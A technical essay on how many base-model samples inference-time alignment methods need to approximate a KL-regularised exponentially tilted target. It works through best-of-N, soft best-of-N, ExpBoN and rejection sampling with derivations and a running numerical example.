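# How many queries it takes to align a generative model at inference time

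## The ideal aligned model and the cost of approaching it

Inference-time alignment methods steer a pretrained generative model while it produces an output, without changing its weights. The user supplies a reward function, which scores each output, and spends extra computation to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In the simplest method, best-of-N, the user draws N complete outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Other methods score unfinished outputs and drop the low-scoring ones early. The pretrained model is called the base model, and the user interacts with it only by sampling from it. It may be a language model, which writes text piece by piece, or a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it over many steps to produce an image, a protein or text.

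Protein design is a typical use. A diffusion model trained on natural proteins produces plausible sequences, but a laboratory wants sequences that are stable or bind to a particular molecule. Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*, point out that useful scores in molecular design often come from physics simulations, which return a number but no gradient to show how to change the design to raise that number. A method that only draws samples and scores them can still use these simulations.

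The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which reinforcement learning adjusts the weights until ordinary draws score well. Most of the computation happens during training, and afterwards each answer takes one ordinary generation. But fine-tuning requires access to the weights, or a provider willing to train the model for the customer. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Monte Carlo* that the most capable models are mostly available only through interfaces that return samples, which leaves developers to rely on prompting or fine-tune an open model instead. OpenAI is also phasing out its fine-tuning service. It opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by the following April thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models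 program* (2024). On May 7, 2026, it closed the service to organisations that had never used it, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives January 6, 2027 as the date after which even active customers cannot start new training jobs. These restrictions apply only to OpenAI's service, and anyone with the hardware can still train an open-weight model.

Someone who does hold the weights may still prefer sampling. Uehara and colleagues observe that many of these methods need no training at all once a reward function is to hand, and that they also work on top of a fine-tuned model. The price is that every delivered output costs more. Hwang and colleagues give a sense of the exchange rate on SciWorld, a benchmark of simulated science tasks. With a Qwen model of 3 billion parameters, their method overtook GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models, once it ran 25 attempts per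 task. The experiments needed a workstation with two desktop GPUs, against a node of eight A100s for GRPO. So the sampler saves on hardware at the start and then pays for 25 attempts on every task, for as long as anyone uses it. (The GRPO scores in this comparison come from another group's paper.)

### The objective and its solution

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain why the obvious goal of maximising expected reward goes wrong. If one output has the highest reward, the best distribution puts all its probability on that output, so the model generates nothing else. This collapse happens even when the reward captures human preferences perfectly. Researchers have found the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

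The standard remedy is a penalty for moving away from the base model. Write p₀(x) for the probability that the base model gives to output x, r(x) for the reward, and q for any distribution over outputs. The objective is

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − α · KL(q ‖ p₀)

where E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q. The KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first:

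KL(q ‖ p₀) = E_q[log(q(x) / p₀(x))]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The temperature α sets how much additional reward is needed to justify a given departure from the base model. A smaller α lowers this requirement, so alignment is stronger.

The distribution that maximises J is the ideal aligned model. To find it, define

p⋆(x) = p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z, with Z = E_p₀[exp(r(x)/α)]

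This is the exponential tilt: take the base probability, multiply it by exp(reward/α), and divide by Z so that the total is one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = α log(p⋆(x)/p₀(x)) + α log Z. Put that into the objective, and the p₀ terms cancel:

J(q) = α log Z − α · KL(q ‖ p⋆)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q equals p⋆, so the tilt p⋆ is the unique maximizer. Sampling from any other q lowers the objective by α times the KL divergence from q to p⋆.

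Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and exp(r/α) as the evidence. For a sampler, it is more useful to know that the tilt changes how often good outputs appear but preserves the base model's relative frequencies among outputs with the same reward.

p⋆ is not easy to sample, even though it has an explicit formula. Z is an average over every output the model could produce, and a commercial interface often does not provide the probabilities p₀(x). The user can still draw from p₀ and compute exp(r/α) for each draw. All the methods in this field use such draws to produce an approximate sample from p⋆, and they differ in how many draws they need.

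### A running example

Suppose the base model gives a good answer once in 100 tries, a good answer earns reward 1 and a bad one earns 0, and α is 0.2. The tilt multiplies the weight of good answers by e⁵, about 148, and leaves the weight of bad ones unchanged. Then Z = 0.01 × 148.4 + 0.99 = 2.47, and the ideal aligned model gives a good answer with probability 1.48 / 2.47, or about 0.60. Its KL divergence from the base model is 0.60 × log(0.60/0.01) + 0.40 × log(0.40/0.99), or about 2.09.

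The "ideal" model answers badly four times in ten because of the KL penalty. A model that always answered well would have a KL divergence of log 100 = 4.61 from the base model. At α = 0.2, its penalty would be 0.92, leaving 0.08 of its reward of 1. The ideal aligned model has an average reward of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.42, which leaves 0.18. A user who finds 40 per cent bad answers unacceptable has chosen too large an α, and drawing more samples for the same target will not help.

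### Measuring closeness

Papers on this subject report two KL divergences that are easy to confuse. Divergence from the base model measures how far a method has moved the output distribution, but not in which direction. A model that always repeated a single bad answer, one with base probability of about 12 per cent, would also have a KL divergence of 2.09 from the base model, with a reward of zero. Divergence from the ideal aligned model measures the distance still to go, and the derivation above converts it directly into lost objective. However, computing it requires probabilities, which a user with only sampling access does not have. The order of the arguments also matters, because KL(p⋆ ‖ q) is infinite if the sampler never produces some output that the ideal model sometimes gives, while KL(q ‖ p⋆) may stay small.

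Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, and it runs from 0 to 1. In the running example, the base model and the ideal one are 0.59 apart, which is the difference in how often they give a good answer. If a sampler is within 0.05 of the ideal aligned model, no event is more than five percentage points too frequent or too rare, and the mean of a reward between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of the ideal model's mean. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the error of a finished output by the sum of the average errors at its generation steps, so an average error of 0.001 at each of 100 steps adds up to at most 0.1. But total variation doesn't account for how bad an event is. A distance of 0.01 may mean a slight change in phrasing, or a harmful output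 once in a hundred draws where the ideal model would give it once in a million.

Regret measures only reward. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the expected true reward of a comparison policy minus the expected true reward achieved. True reward is what the user cares about, and the score used for selection may be an imperfect stand-in for it. How to interpret regret depends on the comparison policy. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) considers both the policy that maximises true reward outright and the exponential tilt. In the running example, the ideal aligned model has a regret of 0.40 against the first. A sampler that always answered well would have a regret of −0.40 against the second, which looks excellent even though the sampler is far from its target distribution.

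A sampler can match the ideal aligned model's mean reward without being close to it. Suppose the good answers in the example come in two kinds, say a short proof and a long one, equally common in the base model. The ideal model gives each with probability 0.30. Now consider a sampler that gives the short proof with probability 0.60, never gives the long one, and treats bad answers as the ideal model does. Its mean reward equals the ideal model's, and its regret against the tilt is zero. Yet the total variation distance is 0.30 and KL(q ‖ p⋆) is 0.60 × log 2, about 0.42. Multiplied by α, that is a loss of 0.08, nearly half of the 0.18 that the ideal model achieves. This hardly matters to a student who wants one correct proof, but it does matter to a laboratory that orders a hundred candidate proteins and receives a hundred variants of one design.

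Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. Aminian and colleagues use it to limit how much the expected reward can increase for a given KL divergence from the base model. In the running example the limit is √(2.09/2), or 1.02, which is uninformative because the reward cannot exceed 1. The limit becomes informative only when the divergence is smaller.

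### What a query costs

In Huang and colleagues' sample-and-evaluate framework, one query returns a complete response, its reward-model score, and its probability under the base model. They measure an algorithm by the total number of queries it makes. This count doesn't depend on the model's architecture or the hardware, so it suits theorems about how many queries any algorithm must make. The framework assumes slightly more access than commercial interfaces usually give, since providers tend to withhold the probability.

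Many methods work on a smaller unit, the generation step. A step is a token or block of tokens for a language model, one round of noise removal for a diffusion model, and one action in the environment for an agent. If the sampler rejects a step, it redraws that step and keeps everything before it. To compare such methods with best-of-N, Madhow and colleagues use effective N, the average base-model compute per delivered output as a multiple of the compute for one ordinary generation. For example, if an output has 100 steps that take equal compute, and a method averages three draws at ten of them and one draw at the other ninety, it makes 120 step draws on average and has an effective N of 1.2. Best-of-N cannot be set to 1.2, because N must be a whole number.

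Effective N is an average and doesn't account for waiting time. A rejection sampler may need one attempt for one output and dozens for the next. Best-of-N always takes N draws, which can run in parallel, whereas a redrawn step has to wait for the step before it.

It also leaves out the compute used for scoring. For Hwang and colleagues, scoring takes little compute because the value model, a small trained network that predicts how well an unfinished attempt will turn out, runs only at the start and at a few checkpoints, and it reads text without generating any. A chemist who runs a docking simulation on every candidate may instead find that drawing candidates takes little compute and the number of reward evaluations limits the search.

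Some methods also need training before they deliver any outputs. Madhow and colleagues separate this one-time work, which consists of collecting outputs from the base model and fitting estimates to them, from the sampling needed for each delivered output. Whether training saves generations overall depends on how many outputs are delivered. If a method uses 10,000 base-model outputs for training and then saves four generations per delivered output, it breaks even after 2,500 deliveries. Cheaper training data lowers that number. Hwang and colleagues trained a value model on attempts by a small open model and then used it to guide GPT-4.1-mini on WebShop, a simulated shopping task. This scored 0.467, compared with 0.488 when the training data came from GPT-4.1-mini's own attempts and 0.403 for best-of-15 with no value model, so the small model's data kept most of the improvement.

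Queries also vary in price. In the same paper, GPT-4.1-mini with guidance scored 0.673 on SciWorld at a cost of $0.06, while best-of-15 with the more expensive GPT-5.1 scored 0.533 at $0.18. Both used 15 attempts per task.

### Strength and accuracy

The user still has to choose the temperature α, which sets the target distribution, and the budget, which determines how accurately the sampler approximates that target. Discussions of inference-time compute often conflate these two choices. In the running example, the target changes with α as follows.

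| Temperature α | Probability of a good answer | KL divergence from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 2.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 4.56 |

A system that gives good answers 7 per cent of the time may be sampling perfectly from the target for α = 0.5, or very badly from the target for α = 0.2. The success rate alone cannot distinguish the two cases, but the user should lower α in the first and use more queries or find a better method in the second. Korbak and colleagues make the general point that choosing a target distribution is separate from approximating it. A system can fail because the target does not express what people want or because the sampler does not reach the target, and extra queries address only the second failure.

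Target strength and sampling accuracy are separate choices, but the number of extra queries accuracy takes depends on the strength. Madhow and colleagues asked LLaDA, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters, for a three-sentence story whose sentences begin with A, B and C, and gave a third of a point for each sentence that began with the right letter. With a sampler that redraws every step until it matches its estimated target exactly, the effective N was 1.56 at α = 0.5, 1.98 at 0.3 and 12.6 at 0.1. An approximate sampler, which judges each step against a learned reference level instead of the highest possible reward, needed only 1.59 for the same α = 0.1 target, so most of the queries for the strong target in this test went to matching it exactly. The approximate sampler's mean reward was 0.917, against 0.923 for the exact one, a gap well within the margins of error. As argued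 above, matching means do not prove matching distributions, but Madhow and colleagues also plot the two reward distributions and find them similar.

The approximate sampler sets strength with α and accuracy with a separate tolerance. Best-of-N has only N, and raising it increases both the cost and how strongly the method favours high reward.

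## Best-of-N and its softened version

Best-of-N draws N independent outputs from the base model and returns the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. In this section, a query means one complete output, so the method's effective N is N.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every reward or adding ten to it leaves the choice unchanged. This makes the method easier to analyse through ranks than through rewards. Let the rank F(x) be the probability that a fresh draw from the base model scores no higher than output x. An output with F = 0.9 scores at least as high as 90% of the base model's outputs. If rewards vary continuously, so that ties never occur, the rank of a base-model draw is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

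### Divergence and win rate without ties

Best-of-N returns the output with the largest of N such ranks. All N ranks fall below u with probability u^N, so the winning rank has density N·u^(N−1), and the output distribution is

q_N(x) = p₀(x) · N · F(x)^(N−1)

The log-ratio of the two distributions is therefore log N + (N−1) log u, and the KL divergence from the base model is its average over winning ranks. Since the winning rank falls below u with probability u^N, raising it to the power N gives a number spread evenly between 0 and 1. The logarithm of such a number averages −1, so log u averages −1/N. This gives

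KL(q_N ‖ p₀) = log N − (N−1)/N

The win rate is the probability that the method's output scores higher than a single fresh draw from the base model, with a tie counting as half a win. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) finds this rate by considering N + 1 draws, with N assigned to best-of-N and the last to the base model. Each draw is equally likely to be the best, so best-of-N has the best one with probability N/(N+1). With four draws, best-of-N wins 80 per cent of comparisons at a KL divergence of 0.64, and with sixteen it wins 94 per cent at 1.84.

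### When the formula overstates the divergence

Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL formula is in general only an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. A language model has a finite number of possible outputs, so each output covers an interval of ranks. We can tell from the output which interval the winning rank fell into, but not the rank itself. Discarding information can never increase the KL divergence between two distributions.

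In the simplest case, a model has two equally likely outputs, with rewards 0 and 1. Best-of-N fails only if all N draws have reward 0, so as N grows it approaches a model that always returns the better output. That model's KL divergence from the base is log 2, or about 0.69. The formula for best-of-N's KL divergence, log N − (N − 1)/N, first exceeds this value at N = 5 and keeps growing without limit. The win rate against the base levels off at 0.75, because half the comparisons end in a tie and each tie counts as half a win.

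The formula is close to the true divergence when the base model rarely produces the same output twice. If all rewards are distinct and no output has a base probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is too high by at most 2N(N−1)δ. For 91 draws and outputs that each have a probability of at most one in a million, that is 0.016. Long free-form answers usually satisfy this condition, but short factual ones do not. With Google's Gemma 9B model and the question "What is the capital of France?", the formula was already well above the true divergence at about 20 draws. Because the formula overstates the divergence, papers that plot reward or win rate against it make best-of-N look worse than it is. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate based on the returned output's probability under the base model. It followed the true divergence closely in their tests, but a user who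 can only sample from the model cannot compute it.

In the running example, best-of-N returns a bad answer only if every draw is bad, so it returns a good one with probability 1 − 0.99^N. This probability is 0.45 with 60 draws and reaches 0.60, the success rate of the ideal aligned model at α = 0.2, with 91. Random tie-breaking preserves the base model's relative frequencies among good answers and among bad ones, so best-of-91 matches the whole ideal distribution almost exactly. The true KL divergence of best-of-91 from the base model is 2.09, while the formula gives 3.52.

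Ties among the bad answers explain nearly all of this difference. Suppose a learned reward model gave every bad answer a slightly different score between 0 and 0.001. The ideal aligned model would barely change, because exp(0.001/0.2) is only 1.005. But best-of-N responds to any difference in score, however small, so whenever a batch contained no good answer, best-of-91 would now return the highest-scoring bad one. The success rate would stay at 0.60, while the KL divergence from the base model would rise to 3.50 and the total variation distance from the ideal model to 0.38. The KL-penalised objective would fall from 0.18 to −0.10, which is below the base model's 0.01.

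### Near-optimal win rates and the exponential tilt

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence from the base model. With continuous rewards, the win rate is the average of F(x), so the problem has the same form as the objective in the previous section, with rank in place of reward. The solution multiplies p₀(x) by exp(c·F(x)) for some constant c, while best-of-N multiplies it by F(x)^(N−1). These two functions have similar shapes, so at equal divergence the win rates always differ by less than one percentage point. The gap is largest at N = 2, where best-of-2 wins 66.7 per cent of comparisons and the best possible distribution wins 67.6 per cent.

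The exponential tilt multiplies p₀(x) by exp(r(x)/α), which depends on the size of the reward, whereas *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) describes best-of-N as an exponential tilt of log F, the logarithm of the rank. A three-answer example from *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows how much this difference can matter. The answers have rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, and their probabilities under the base model are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The results below compare best-of-5 with two alternatives that have the same KL divergence from the base model, 0.60.

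| Distribution | Lowest answer | Middle answer | Top answer | Mean reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Best-of-5 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Highest possible win rate | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.77 |
| Exponential tilt (α about 0.30) | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

The middle answer outranks three-quarters of the base model's draws, so a method based on ranks treats it as nearly as good as the top one. Best-of-5 returns it more than half the time. But the middle answer's reward is only a fifth of the top answer's, and the tilt returns it slightly less often than the base model does. Best-of-5 has very nearly the highest win rate possible at this divergence, but its mean reward is a quarter lower than the tilt's. The two distributions are 0.36 apart in total variation.

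Whether best-of-N or its softened version is better depends on what the rewards mean. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue for judging methods by win rate in open-ended tasks such as dialogue. Developers usually train reward models for these tasks on pairs of answers in which a judge has marked the better one. These labels reveal little about how much better it is, and Sriraman and Block question whether a true numerical reward exists at all for such tasks. They prove that best-of-N is optimal for win rate if the user chooses N well, since too many draws can lower true quality when the reward model is wrong. Huang and colleagues had found best-of-N suboptimal, but they measured expected reward.

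The argument from pairwise data is much weaker for a laboratory whose reward is a measured or simulated binding strength, because the size of an improvement has physical meaning and a tiny improvement should not count as much as a large one. If rewards are only 0 or 1, the disagreement disappears because the win rate increases linearly with the success rate.

Best-of-N can equal the exponential tilt exactly, but only for special reward distributions. The two agree when F(x)^(N−1) is proportional to exp(r(x)/α). *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows that, when draws almost surely have distinct rewards, this requires the shortfall from the highest reward to follow an exponential distribution with mean α(N−1), which is 18 for α = 0.2 and N = 91. An exponential distribution has no upper limit, so a continuous reward between 0 and 1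 can never satisfy the condition. The running example avoids this restriction because it has only two reward levels, and any method that makes one level more common and preserves relative frequencies within each level is a tilt for some α.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar also prove that the two distributions approach each other as outputs get longer. They model text as a Markov chain, in which the next token depends on a limited stretch of preceding text, and assume that the reward is a sum of local terms. The result offers little help in choosing N, because the number of draws has to grow exponentially with length. At a divergence of 0.01 per token, an output of 1,000 tokens needs e¹⁰, or about 22,000 draws. They also prove only that the divergence between the two distributions goes to zero per token, so it may still grow over the whole output.

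### N as a coarse control

In the running example, N = 91 corresponds to α = 0.2 only because the base model succeeds once in 100 tries. If it succeeded once in ten, the ideal aligned model at the same α would succeed with probability 0.94, and 27 draws would be enough to match it. If it succeeded once in 1,000, that probability would be 0.13, and matching it would take about 138 draws. A user who fixes N for all prompts therefore applies a different α to prompts with different success rates. To keep α the same, the user would have to know the base model's success rate on each prompt in advance.

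Extra draws can't improve accuracy either, because they move the output distribution past the target. A user who reaches the target at N = 91 and then doubles the budget gets a success rate of 0.84, which is 0.24 away from the ideal model at α = 0.2.

The smallest step in best-of-N, from N = 1 to N = 2, doubles the compute. With continuous rewards, it also raises the win rate from 50 to 67 per cent and the KL divergence from 0 to 0.19. A provider limited to 20 per cent more compute could draw a second output for a random fifth of requests, but stronger selection would still require more compute.

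When N is large, consecutive values of N give similar divergences, and the difficulty is the number of draws required. The formula for the divergence is then roughly log N − 1, so each additional unit of divergence takes about 2.7 times as many draws. Going from a divergence of 3 to one of 5 means increasing N from about 55 to about 400.

Gui and colleagues see an advantage in having no explicit setting for divergence. The KL divergence between two distributions over text is hard to estimate, and a training procedure that penalises an estimate may exploit its errors. In their experiments, response length varied widely between models without a corresponding difference in estimated KL. This is a good reason to be wary of methods that rely on such estimates, but less of a reason to give up control of α, because a sampler can use α without estimating a divergence. Gui and colleagues also fine-tune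 a model to imitate best-of-N, which avoids drawing N outputs for each answer.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N changes only the last step of the algorithm. The user draws n complete outputs and scores them as before, then picks one at random, with output i having probability

exp(rᵢ/α) / [exp(r₁/α) + … + exp(rₙ/α)]

The number of draws, now written as lower-case n, no longer has to set the strength. When α is very large, all n outputs are equally likely and the result is an ordinary draw from the base model. As α approaches zero, the method always selects the highest-scoring output, as best-of-N does. If α stays fixed and n grows, the output distribution converges to the ideal aligned model.

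To see why, write w(x) for exp(r(x)/α), so that Z is the average of w under the base model. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* derives the output distribution as

q_n(x) = p₀(x) · w(x) · E[1/W]

where W is the average weight in a batch made up of x and n − 1 other draws. The ideal aligned model has the same form, with 1/Z in place of E[1/W]. Soft best-of-N is therefore the exponential tilt with a batch average standing in for Z, and it is accurate when n draws are enough to estimate Z well.

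The convergence theorem makes this precise. Jensen's inequality states that the average of 1/W is at least 1 divided by the average of W. This gives a lower bound on q_n(x), and applying the inequality again to the average log-ratio yields

KL(p⋆ ‖ q_n) ≤ log(1 + V/n), with V = Var(w)/Z²

The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n once n is large compared with V, the relative variance of the weights. V is large when a few rare outputs carry most of the total weight. For rewards between 0 and 1, V can be as large as about e^(1/α)/4 when α is small, so the guarantee can require many more draws when the tilt is strong. For every such reward function, 369 draws are enough to keep the divergence below 0.1 at α = 0.2, but the same guarantee takes about 55,000 draws at α = 0.1. Researchers who need a close approximation use large batches. For example, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*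 (2026) approximates the tilt in its experiments by reweighting 8,192 sampled responses for each prompt.

The bound can be far larger than the actual divergence for a particular problem. In the running example, V is about 35, so at n = 1,000 the bound is 0.035, while the actual divergence is about 0.0005.

With small batches, though, soft best-of-N falls well short of its target. At n = 60, the batch contains no good answer 55 per cent of the time, so the method has to return a bad one. Another 33 per cent of batches contain exactly one good answer. That answer has a weight of 148, against a total of 59 for the bad answers, so the method picks it with probability 0.72. Including the batches with two or more good answers, the overall success rate is 0.34. The ideal aligned model would have that success rate at an α of about 0.25, so a user who sets α to 0.2 gets noticeably weaker alignment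 than requested.

Best-of-60 does better, with 0.45, because it never picks a bad answer when the batch contains a good one. The ideal model gives bad answers 40 per cent of the time, but soft best-of-N gives them too often when the batch is small, because it picks a bad answer whenever the batch has no good one and sometimes even when it has.

*ExpBoN* (Liu, Wan and Gündüz, 2026) reduces this shortfall by changing the noise used to choose an output. Soft best-of-N is equivalent to adding independent Gumbel noise to each r/α and returning the output with the highest total. ExpBoN adds exponential noise with mean 1 instead. Liu and colleagues prove that its output is then an exact draw from the ideal aligned model with probability 1 − ρⁿ, where ρ = 1 − Z/exp(r_max/α) and r_max is the highest possible reward. Each additional draw multiplies the error by ρ, so the error eventually shrinks much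 faster than 1/n.

In the running example, ρ is 0.983. With 60 draws, ExpBoN produces an exact draw with probability 0.64 and a bad answer otherwise, so its success rate is 0.64 × 0.60 = 0.38. The table shows how often each method gives a good answer, with α = 0.2 for the two randomised methods and a target of 0.60.

| Draws | Best-of-N | Soft best-of-N | ExpBoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
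| 91 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

If a user knew that 91 was the right number of draws, plain best-of-N would work best. Otherwise, the other two methods are safer, because more draws bring them closer to the target without overshooting it. Liu and colleagues find a similar advantage for exponential noise in the three-answer example above, this time with α = 0.5. After ten draws, the KL divergence from the ideal model to ExpBoN's output distribution is 0.0004, compared with 0.006 for soft best-of-N.

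The second parameter, α, makes strength continuous and allows two adjustments that best-of-N does not. With n fixed at 60, the user can obtain any success rate between the base model's 0.01 and best-of-60's 0.45 by changing α. This can be done after drawing the outputs and requires no further queries. A user who is satisfied with α can increase n to get a more accurate sample from the same target.

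Soft best-of-n still needs a whole number of draws, so even the mildest tilt requires at least two complete outputs. At α = 1, where the ideal model gives a good answer 2.7 per cent of the time, soft best-of-2 doubles the number of outputs drawn and reaches only 1.5 per cent. A smaller α can't make up for too few draws either. With 60 draws, the highest possible success rate is 0.45, which best-of-60 achieves, so no α will bring soft best-of-60 up to 0.60. The algorithm also draws all n outputs for every request, even when the first is already good.

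## Exact sampling from whole outputs

Rejection sampling draws complete outputs one at a time and stops at the first one it accepts. The user chooses α and supplies the maximum possible reward, r_max. The sampler then accepts each draw x with probability

exp((r(x) − r_max)/α)

and otherwise discards it and draws again. An output with the maximum reward always passes. In the running example, a bad answer passes with probability e⁻⁵, or about once in 148 tries. A query is again one complete output, until the discussion of QAlign below.

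### Why the accepted output is exact

The probability that a round draws x and accepts it is p₀(x) · exp((r(x) − r_max)/α). Adding this up over all outputs gives Z/exp(r_max/α), the probability that a round accepts anything at all. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the distribution of an accepted output:

p₀(x) · exp(r(x)/α) / Z = p⋆(x)

The maximum reward cancels, and what remains is the exponential tilt. Rounds are independent, so earlier rejections have no effect on this distribution.

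The number of draws is random. Its average is 1 divided by the acceptance probability:

expected draws = exp(r_max/α) / Z

In the running example this is 148.4 / 2.47, or about 60. This is also the largest value of p⋆(x)/p₀(x), because the ideal aligned model gives a good answer about 60 times as often as the base model. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) calls this ratio the sequence-level coverage coefficient. It is high when the base model gives little probability to outputs that are likely under the ideal model.

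### Sixty draws instead of 91

Best-of-N needs 91 draws to reach the same distribution. Each draw is good with probability 0.01, so a batch of 91 contains 0.91 good answers on average. But best-of-91 returns only 0.60 good answers per request on average, because some batches contain two or more and it returns only one. Rejection sampling stops at the first good answer, so it returns every good answer it draws, an average of 0.60 per request.

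No exact method that returns one of its own draws can use fewer draws on average than rejection sampling. To return a good answer 60 per cent of the time, such a method must draw an average of at least 0.60 good answers per request, which takes 60 draws on average if 1 per cent of draws are good. The same argument applies to any output x and any reward function, so the average number of draws must be at least the largest ratio p⋆(x)/p₀(x), and rejection sampling achieves this minimum.

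Best-of-91 would also average 60 draws if it stopped at its first good answer. But the right limit on draws depends on the base model's success rate, whereas the acceptance rule depends only on α and r_max. The acceptance rule would average 9.4 draws if the base model succeeded once in ten tries, and 129 if it succeeded once in 1,000. In both cases its output would follow the ideal aligned model at α = 0.2, so the user can apply one α to every prompt without measuring the prompt's difficulty.

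Some requests take far more draws than the average. In the running example, half of all requests finish within 42 draws, but about one in 100 takes more than 270. To shorten the wait, a user can draw a batch in parallel and take the first accepted output, though some draws will go unused.

### Stronger targets and looser bounds

A smaller α makes the sampler less likely to accept an output whose reward is below the maximum. How many more queries this takes depends on how often the base model produces outputs with rewards near the maximum. The table compares the running example with a prompt whose rewards follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, where the maximum is still 1.

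| Temperature α | Running example: mean reward | Running example: draws | Bell curve: mean reward | Bell curve: draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.7 | 0.51 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 6.9 | 0.52 | 2.7 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 60 | 0.55 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 0.996 | 100 | 0.60 | 90 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 100 | 0.70 | 3,000 |

In the running example, the number of draws needed levels off at 100, because the base model produces an output with the maximum reward once in 100 tries and the sampler always accepts it. With the bell curve, the number doesn't level off in practice, because outputs with rewards near 1 are so rare that the sampler nearly always has to accept a lower reward. At α = 0.05, it accepts only about one in 400 of the outputs with reward 0.7. Best-of-27 reaches the same mean reward of 0.70, though with about half the spread. For someone who cares only about mean reward, exact sampling would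 use more than a hundred times as many draws just to get the right distribution.

The user also has to know r_max. Suppose the user in the running example assumes a maximum of 1.5 when the true one is 1. The accepted outputs still follow the tilt exactly, but every acceptance probability falls by a factor of e^(0.5/0.2), about 12, and the average rises to 730 draws. With an assumed maximum of 2, the average is 8,900. A loose bound raises the number of draws by a larger factor when α is smaller. Madhow and colleagues, who apply exact rejection at each generation step, give this as the reason it becomes impractical for strong alignment.

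Guessing too low takes fewer draws but gives the wrong result. With an assumed maximum of 0.8, good answers would need an acceptance probability above 1, so the sampler accepts them all. It now accepts bad answers with probability e⁻⁴. The number of draws falls to 36 and the success rate to 0.36, which is the ideal model's rate at α = 0.25. The user would get weaker alignment than requested, with no warning.

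### Capping the ratio and the number of draws

Accepting every output with a reward above some reference c can still be a sensible compromise. The sampler accepts any other output x with probability exp((r(x) − c)/α). Outputs above c then appear less often than they should. In the bell-curve example at α = 0.05, lowering c from 1 to 0.9 reduces the average from 3,000 draws to about 410, and the total variation distance from the ideal model is only 0.01. With c = 0.8, the sampler averages 60 draws and the distance is 0.08. Because c can take any value, the user can finely adjust the balance between fewer draws and closeness to the ideal model.

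*Sampling from Discrete Energy-Based Models with Quality/Efficiency Trade-offs* (2021) develops this approach under the name quasi-rejection sampling. The method works even when a bound on the probability ratio is unknown or doesn't exist, and it provides estimates of both the acceptance rate and the distance from the target. For an exponential tilt, the share of target probability above the cap is easy to estimate from scored base-model draws. The estimate is the average amount by which exp(r/α) exceeds exp(c/α), counting outputs below c as zero, divided by the average of exp(r/α). I would be careful with a small sample, because it may miss the rare outputs that carry the most weight.

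A user may also need to limit the number of draws, n. Block and Polyanskiy analyse both limits together in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (2023). If the ratio p⋆(x)/p₀(x) never exceeds M, the probability that all n draws are rejected is at most e^(−n/M). When that happens, the sampler returns one of the rejected draws at random, and the probability of this failure bounds the total variation distance between the sampler's output distribution and the target. With M = 60, 180 draws guarantee a distance of at most 0.05. The sampler stops at the first acceptance, so it uses fewer than 60 draws on average.

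When the ratio is unbounded or M is enormous, Block and Polyanskiy cut the target off at a chosen ratio and run the sampler on what is left. The error has two parts: the target probability beyond the cut, and the chance of running out of draws. A higher cut reduces the former and requires more draws to control the latter. How quickly the total error falls depends on how much target probability sits at very high ratios, and they bound this with a divergence between the target and the base model. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of ε takes

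- V/ε draws if the chi-squared divergence is V (this is the relative variance of the weights from the soft best-of-N bound);
- exp(D/ε) draws if only the KL divergence, D = KL(p⋆ ‖ p₀), is known.

Halving the error doubles the number of draws under the chi-squared bound and squares it under the KL bound. Block and Polyanskiy prove nearly matching lower bounds, so a better selection rule cannot remove this dependence in the worst case. Their argument starts from the fact that choosing one of n draws can make an output at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. With 30 draws in the running example, no selection rule can succeed more than 30 per cent of the time, so every rule remains at least 0.30 from the ideal model.

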